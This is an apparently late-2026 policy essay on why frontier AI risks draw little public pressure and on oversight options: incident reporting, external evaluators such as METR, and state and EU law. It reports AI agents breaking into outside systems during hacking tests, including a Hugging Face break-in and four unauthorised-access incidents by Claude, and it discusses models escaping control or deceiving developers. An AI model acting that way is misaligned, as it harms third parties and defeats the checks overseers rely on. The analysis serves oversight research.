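Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, was running focus groups on AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in which conservatives and liberals heard a script arguing for safety rules. In late July the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' worries with an account of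 the break-in, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched.

The break-in may not explain all of the difference, because the firm had also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. But the comparison suggests that an incident can persuade people who don't trust the industry's warnings. Most of the August participants had never heard of the break-in, which shows how little attention it had received, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

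The staff warnings got much more coverage. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in a poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

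It is harder to tell whether these events changed people's opinions, because few pollsters asked the same question before and after July. Reuters and Quinnipiac University have both asked about AI's effects since March. The figures on the speed of AI development come from different pollsters, who worded their questions differently: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

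| Opinion | Earlier | September 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August (Reuters) | 39% in September (Reuters) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different in March (Quinnipiac University) | 53% in September (Quinnipiac University) |
| AI is moving too fast | 63% in February (Pew Research Center), 71% in May (Tech Newsday) | 64% in September (Labow) |
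| AI is the biggest issue, or the main reason for a vote | 1% in June (Echelon Insights) | 1% in November (Cygnal) |

The rise from 36% to 39% was the basis for a headline about a "new high", but it may be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

which is more than the change. Both polls also came after the break-in, so they can't show what it did.

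Fear of extinction may have grown, but the polls are hard to compare because their questions differ. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Each question is easier to say yes to than the one before. A person can think extinction unlikely and still call it a moderate risk, or be somewhat concerned about it.

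YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers too long a period to show whether September's warnings had an effect. But the split is consistent with the focus groups, in which conservatives distrusted what AI executives said. It could also make campaigning harder, because an issue associated with one party can lose supporters in the other.

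*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans yet think either party has an advantage on AI, though 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling it. Opposition parties took up both smart meters and GM food as issues, so the Democrats may well try to do the same with AI.

There is less evidence of organised action. On 18 September protesters marched outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, calls them a "small but vocal contingent". That is a hostile writer's impression, not a head count, so it can't show whether the warnings had brought more people out. A march in London that February drew about 300 people, which PauseAI, one of its organisers, considered a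 big step forward. More than twice as many signed the petition against number-plate readers in Wylie, Texas, although signing is easier than marching.

Google searches are another possible sign of interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence warning, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose with the news of Adam Raine's suicide. By this measure, one family's story attracted more interest than years of expert warnings. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the period after the break-in.

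California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The September polls and the midterm elections came before the lawsuit, so they can't show its effect. The lawsuit may matter later, because a trial would name a responsible company and put its internal messages in front of reporters. But a state attorney general can sue without any public movement behind the case.

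### Why many warnings pass

Political scientists call a sudden, widely seen event a focusing event when it pushes an issue up the agenda and opens a chance to change policy. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, added that the event should be rare and either do harm or suggest that worse is coming. The harm should be concentrated in one place or community, and the public should hear about it at the same time as officials, who then have no time to prepare a reassuring explanation.

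The Hugging Face break-in meets only some of these conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the victim was a technology company. Reuters reports that neither company knew about the break-in at first. The full story took weeks to come out, whereas English pupils all learned their A-level grades on the same morning.

Even a disaster tends to produce rules against the specific thing people saw. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists accidents and discoveries in several industries with the policies that followed. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers to have double hulls. Public concern about climate change also rose soon afterwards, but the rise seems mostly unrelated to the spill. Similarly, if an AI agent hacks a company, the result may be stricter rules for testing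 AI hacking skills, without restricting other uses of AI inside AI companies.

Deaths alone aren't enough either. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and some scientists and politicians think it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. By the end of 2023 this had led to some attempts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant change in policy. In Arnold's terms, everybody noticed the harm but couldn't agree on its cause. An epidemic that began with help from an AI model could leave people with the same uncertainty. The list also probably makes warnings look more effective than they are, since people tend to remember the ones that led to action.

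An event's effect also depends on whether anyone is ready to use it. Birkland compared American earthquakes with hurricanes and found that earthquakes changed Congress's agenda more, because scientists and engineers had organised around them and had proposals to offer. Frontier AI has plenty of such experts. The Engagious participants supported specific measures, such as government testing and a way to switch models off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If a more harmful incident occurs, campaigners will have popular proposals ready, even if few people march for them.

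The online reaction to an incident can also give a misleading picture of public opinion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a focusing event and analyses 3.8 million tweets from the following two months. The discussion became more critical, mostly because sceptics joined later rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A viral resignation letter might likewise fill social media with people who were already worried.

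A warning about the ozone layer did work, and quickly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases under the Montreal Protocol. Governments had already adopted a weaker treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, before the scientists published, though AI Impacts credits the discovery with that treaty too.

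People couldn't see the ozone layer thinning, but they understood skin cancer and could stop buying spray cans. A few companies made most of the gases responsible, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. Governments therefore reached a treaty without mass protests. It is harder for AI companies to back down, because they have promised investors more capable models and nobody has a harmless substitute for such models.

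### The nuclear freeze

On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to call for an end to the nuclear arms race. A nuclear war between the superpowers had never happened, and it would have threatened people in every town, with no way to opt out. The reasoning that explains the lack of protest over frontier AI would therefore have predicted no mass protest against nuclear weapons.

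The campaign's demand came from Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher who proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters took this "freeze" to town meetings in New England and then to state ballots. Ten states voted on it in 1982, and only Arizona rejected it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

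Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren saw the pictures, and many adults had lived through the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War. These memories surely helped bring people out to protest. But they were fresher in the early 1970s, when there was much less protest against nuclear weapons, so they can't explain why the crowds came in 1982.

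By then, relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and members of Ronald Reagan's administration were talking about surviving a nuclear war. One defence official, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that people could dig a hole and cover it with doors and earth, and that with enough shovels "everybody's going to make it". Remarks like this were signals in Slovic's sense, because they suggested that the people in charge didn't understand the danger. Hubinger's estimate is a different kind of signal, because it shows that someone in the industry takes the danger seriously. That may frighten some people and reassure others that experts are working on it.

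The new missiles were also planned for particular places, where neighbours could oppose them. NATO planned to put American cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, where women set up a protest camp in 1981. Some 30,000 women surrounded the base in December 1982. The American air force wanted to move 200 MX missiles between 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers objected, and so did the leaders of the Mormon church, many of whose members lived nearby. Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981. These disputes resembled the fights over data centres, except that the neighbours were resisting the dangerous thing itself, whereas a town that stops a data centre doesn't stop an AI model.

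Churches also gave the movement members it didn't have to recruit. Congregations already met every week and had halls, mailing lists and trusted leaders. In 1983, America's Catholic bishops published a long letter condemning the arms race. This fits McAdam's finding that movements tend to grow inside existing groups. Frontier AI could gain similar allies. Soon after his election in 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he chose his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution. But a pope's concern is still far from organized campaigning in parishes, such as collecting signatures for petitions.

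The freeze was easy to understand. Voters didn't need to know how a missile worked to want both sides to stop making more, and because the freeze applied to both sides, campaigners could answer the objection that America would fall behind. Campaigners on AI face the same objection about China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China wouldn't restrain itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries.

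A freeze on AI would be less popular than a slowdown, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% preferred slowing down, while 30% preferred stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. "Slow down" is a poor demand for a campaign because it includes no target and no way to check compliance. Checking would be harder than it was for Soviet missile silos, which American satellites could count, because outsiders often learn about an unreleased model only when its developer discloses it.

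Most people had no everyday use for nuclear warheads, whereas 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful in YouGov's October 2025 survey. Most respondents in the same survey thought AI might well destroy humanity. People could support strict rules for AI and keep using it, as they do with cars. But someone who depends on a chatbot at work may hesitate to join a campaign that could take it away.

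An earlier campaign against the bomb made the danger more personal. In the late 1950s, scientists in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth and found that they contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance from nuclear tests that reached children largely through milk. Mothers who might have found deterrence theory remote could understand that danger. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere. The treaty dealt with fallout but allowed testing to continue underground, and the arms race went on. The everyday approach to AI has likewise addressed harms people can see in their own lives without stopping the larger danger.

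The freeze movement aimed directly at the arms race and attracted far larger crowds, but it never won a freeze. The House passed a nonbinding resolution, and the Senate didn't pass one. Historians still argue about how much the protests contributed to the 1987 treaty that removed the new missiles from Europe. Large majorities of Americans supported a freeze in polls, yet Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984.

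## What this means for oversight

If governments act mainly under public pressure, they may neglect some of the worst risks from AI, which have brought few people onto the streets. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Governments tend to oversee a technology when many people press them to.
2. People mostly press for oversight when a deployment has certain features, such as a mandate, a visible site or a traceable victim, and when somebody can organise them.
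3. Some of the gravest frontier risks lack most of those features.

If all three are true, those risks will probably get less oversight than they warrant, though that also depends on how much they warrant. ITIF, which dismissed worries about superhuman AI as science fiction, could accept all three and still think frontier AI gets enough attention.

The fights over cameras, meters and data centres support the second premise, with some exceptions. The third would still hold if other analysts rated the frontier risks a step higher. The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives a simple version of it, in which people learn of a technology's harms and demand action, and politicians usually respond with new rules. It mentions cars, television and the internet, but it doesn't look for rules that were adopted without public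 alarm.

### Rules that came without crowds

Aviation has some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, and no mass movement demanded them. In 1926 Congress put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, largely because manufacturers and airlines wanted it. They thought people wouldn't fly until they believed flying was safe. Crashes led to many of the later rules. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a new agency to manage the airspace.

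Bank capital is an even quieter case. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. In 1988 central bankers and regulators from a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel that an international bank's capital should be at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Few people outside finance noticed. Regulators had seen the Latin American debt crisis nearly ruin several large banks, and American banks wanted their Japanese competitors to follow the same rule. After the crash of 2008, regulators agreed on much tougher standards in 2010, a year before protesters occupied Wall Street.

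In the United States, stricter oversight of medicines followed disasters. After a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that led to routine inspection of new drugs. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, later kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. She could hold up the drug only because of the 1938 law, and the delay spared the country most of the harm from thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate drug companies was struggling in Congress when *The Washington Post* reported on thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened version that October.

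Governments sometimes regulate without a public backlash, either because an industry wants customers to trust it or because officials have seen a failure up close. Both reasons are weaker for frontier AI. An airline loses passengers if they are afraid of crashing, but a model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers to lose. Officials have seen break-ins by AI agents, but nothing like a plane crash or a bank run.

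California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is a closer test. Advocacy groups including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and it became law in September 2025 without mass protest. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protection, and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure.

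Public pressure might have saved those provisions, but popular bills lose parts too. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on children's chatbots, a cause with far more public sympathy. The evidence supports a weaker first premise, that governments can regulate without public pressure, but companies and officials then have more influence over details such as a clause on internal models, whose loss few voters would notice.

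### Fire alarms and police patrols

In the early 1980s many scholars thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies, because it rarely investigated them systematically. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress was supervising them by a different method. Under police-patrol oversight, legislators or inspectors examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. Under fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, object to it and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

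McCubbins and Schwartz thought politicians would sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Politicians who patrol spend most of their time examining conduct that nobody minds, and they can still miss the violations that voters care about. With fire alarms, other people do most of the work of finding problems, and a politician who responds to a complaint gets credit from the person who made it.

A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to prefer fire alarms to patrols. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 decisions a year, 10 of which are dangerous. A patrol that inspects a random 100 of them will find one dangerous decision on average. If the people affected notice and report six in ten dangerous decisions, fire alarms will find six a year with almost no work by inspectors. But if people notice only one in a hundred, fire alarms will find one every ten years on average, and the patrol will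 find ten times as many.

The theory assumes, as Hall and Miler (2008) note, that groups with a grievance will "invariably" raise the alarm. That is reasonable for an electricity company's customers, who get a bill every month. It fails for a hidden flaw in an unreleased model, because the people it might eventually harm have no grievance yet and don't know the model exists. If the first harm they can see is a catastrophe, they will complain too late to prevent it. Officials may also take the lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

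Legislators must also decide whether to believe an alarm. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) revisits the theory to examine what legislators can learn from one. A committee may learn very little when one scientist warns of extinction and another calls the idea absurd, but anyone can compare a pupil's grade with the teacher's estimate.

Break-ins by Anthropic's models show that a harm can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was discovered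 only in August, when staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set the scan had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The search was a kind of police patrol, though Anthropic was inspecting itself and using Claude to check Claude's conduct. The episode supports routine inspection because Anthropic's scans found the break-ins and preparing for an outsider's visit exposed a gap in those scans. But the search targeted one known kind of incident, so it provides little evidence about kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for.

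### What the law requires

California oversees AI developers mainly by requiring them to publish information. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

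A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public can't see them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the European Union's approach, in which developers report to regulators, but California also relies on private reports for internal use.

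New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours; California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds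 outside evaluation in many cases. But the act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts earlier research and development. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally to help build products sold in Europe.

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of a frontier developer. California's law requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to undergo one. So on paper, only the European Commission has the inspection powers to look for violations as a police patrol does, and those powers are weakest for models that companies use only internally.

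### Inspectors inside the company

Voluntary inspection has moved faster than the law. METR, an American non-profit, ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could escape the companies' control. The trial came close to a routine patrol because it covered several companies at once and didn't need a complaint to start it.

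METR has also reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks several times. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company monitors internal use of its models and how it reviews a model before staff start using it.

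*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the danger that models would act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher.

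The review could establish whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion, but not whether the facts in the argument were correct or complete, because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and other researchers can't check that judgement without seeing them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The finding also depends on the models' limits, so it has to be checked again whenever the models improve.

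Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, using extensive private data, found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

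Deeper access made the evidence harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This arrangement is sensible if publishing the details would speed up the AI race, but readers have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

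In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks it isn't, mainly because METR is too close to the company to be independent. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away.

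The point about authority is correct. The charge that METR can't be independent is less convincing, because METR disagreed with Anthropic on important points in two of its reviews. Those disagreements did the company little harm, though. A finding that required Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a harder test, but METR couldn't enforce one.

Legal authority isn't enough either. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them. A government inspectorate for AI would need METR's expertise, a regulator's powers, and officials willing to use those powers before anything has visibly gone wrong.

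### Making hidden events visible

Incident reports can give regulators some of the information that victims supply in other industries. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction, but their warning never reached the pilots who crashed. In 1976 the American government set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. Those who report promptly usually aren't penalised for unintentional violations.

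California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, but only one could apply to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a thief could copy a frontier model without triggering the duty to report. Loss of control also counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the remaining category covers harm from a catastrophe that has already happened.

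OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable under that law. Nobody was hurt, and the break-in began in a test of hacking skills. A regulator could reply that the test wasn't supposed to produce deception or an attack on a real company. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents that caused no harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. Aviation safety relies on reports of such incidents.

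A broader reporting duty would let companies decide what to report, and they could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. Heavy fines for incidents might also discourage staff from recording them. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who report honest mistakes. It would be harder to win public support for such protection in AI, because people may want to punish a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers.

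Employees can help because they are among the few people who can see a danger before it reaches the public, and they can raise the alarm for people who don't know they are at risk. California bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. An engineer who comes across a problem outside that role must rely on ordinary labour law. Contractors have lost even the protection that the original bill offered them, although it was contractors who held the chats with Anthropic's weapons filters turned off.

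The best objection to relying on whistleblowers is that it depends on employees being willing to speak. Many own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and most like their colleagues and believe in the company's mission. They may also not recognise a flaw that the company's own tests have missed. Protecting whistleblowers makes reporting less risky, but employees can only report flaws that someone has found.

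### Borrowing a popular cause

Campaigners could attach rules for frontier AI to causes that already have mass support. A bill to protect children from chatbots might also require outside testing of a developer's most capable models, including those it hasn't released. The message tests in the previous section suggest this would help, since concerns about jobs and children move people far more than extinction does. But legislators can keep the popular parts of a bill and drop the rest, and few of its supporters would complain.

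Anger can also produce a rule that misses the hazard. European rules on genetically modified food, for example, depend more on how scientists altered a crop than on any known danger in eating it. Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 may have done more harm. The government closed eight reactors within months and planned to close the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. That number depends on what Germany would otherwise have built, but the policy did reduce a dreaded risk while increasing a familiar one that drew few protests.

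Data-centre moratoria have the same weakness when used to control frontier AI. A local ban usually sends a developer to another county, state or country. Fewer data centres overall could mean less capable models, because frontier companies need enormous computing power, but the 16 projects that opponents stopped between July and September 2026 were only about 1% of the roughly 1,500 planned, and many of the 1,500 will never be used to train a frontier model.

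If bans did reduce a company's total computing power, the delay would depend on how fast that power was growing. If it multiplies by g every year and bans remove a share s of what the company would have had, the company falls behind by

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

If a company's computing power triples every year, losing 5% of it sets the company back about 17 days, and losing half sets it back nearly eight months. The formula assumes that growth then continues at the old rate, so it understates the effect of a ban that slows growth for years. It also leaves out software improvements that let a company do the same work with less computing power.

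A company short of computing power could keep its research going by limiting customers' use or raising prices, so a shortage might reduce public uses of AI before internal ones. Existing data centres would keep running, and a ban on new ones would not make existing models any worse at hacking. A zoning ban would not require anyone to use the delay well, but even a few months could be valuable if researchers made models safer or governments wrote better rules in that time.

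Local moratoria probably shift frontier risk elsewhere more than they reduce it, and delay it slightly. A national moratorium, like the one some leading House Democrats have urged, would slow American companies more. Whether it reduced the risk would depend on how much construction moved abroad and how the host countries supervised the companies.

The power to refuse a permit might be more useful as a bargaining tool. A government could approve a data centre on condition that any frontier developer using it accepts outside inspection. Californian cities have little room to try this, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Residents can still block the building over noise or water, but their council can't regulate the risks from the models inside that most worry the experts. Congress or a state legislature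 could use the same leverage, though companies would then have a reason to build wherever the conditions were weaker.

### Regulators who don't follow the headlines

An expert agency with secure funding could keep inspecting AI companies when voters lose interest, and resist popular but useless rules when voters panic. Central banks and aviation regulators work somewhat like this. The agency could also compare risks that voters never weigh against each other, such as a data centre's water use and a model's ability to help with an attack.

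An agency protected from public opinion can still be influenced by the industry it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they had expertise the agency lacked. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency overseeing frontier AI would be at least as tempted to delegate, because companies have most of the computing power and can pay researchers far more than a government can.

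Policies made without voters' involvement can also end up without defenders. American cities adopted fluoridation most readily when officials decided quietly. Some of those decisions lasted for decades, but residents who had never had a say could later support politicians who promised to end it. If an AI regulator worked entirely in private, one embarrassing failure could likewise lead voters to back politicians who promised to abolish it. To reduce that risk, the regulator could publish its inspection results with sensitive details removed, and a legislature could review its budget and powers at fixed intervals without being able to direct individual cases. Legislators would first have to create the agency, which is difficult while so few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

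### Deploying quietly

Companies can also learn from past backlashes. To avoid protest over a powerful model, a company could keep it in-house, expand its use gradually and put the computers somewhere remote. Customers would receive no notice, and opponents would have no launch date to organise around. These steps would remove the features of a deployment that provoke people without making the model any safer.

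SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep models internal. A company must publish a report on a model when it "deploys" it, which the law defines as making it available to third parties other than those who develop or evaluate it. The public learns about a model that never leaves the company only if the company chooses to disclose it, apart from whatever the company's general framework says about internal use. Companies can also face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little in them.

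*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better, and pointed out that it had helped pass SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

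None of this shows that Anthropic kept Model 2 internal to avoid attention. A company may hold back a model because it is expensive to run, because testing isn't finished, or because it would be dangerous in public hands, a reason many safety advocates would applaud. Anthropic has also disclosed a good deal that it could have kept private. Mowshowitz lists a section of the company's August report on agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions and with access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures bring bad headlines, which a competitor can avoid by never looking for these incidents.

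Regulators could reduce the advantage of keeping deployments quiet by basing their rules on what a model can do and how much a company relies on it, instead of on its release. A developer would then have to submit to outside inspection before letting a new model edit critical code or run experiments unsupervised. The line would be hard to set because internal models change continuously and a company could divide one large change into many small ones. Inspectors with regular access to the company's records could at least compare a model's tasks from one quarter to the next.
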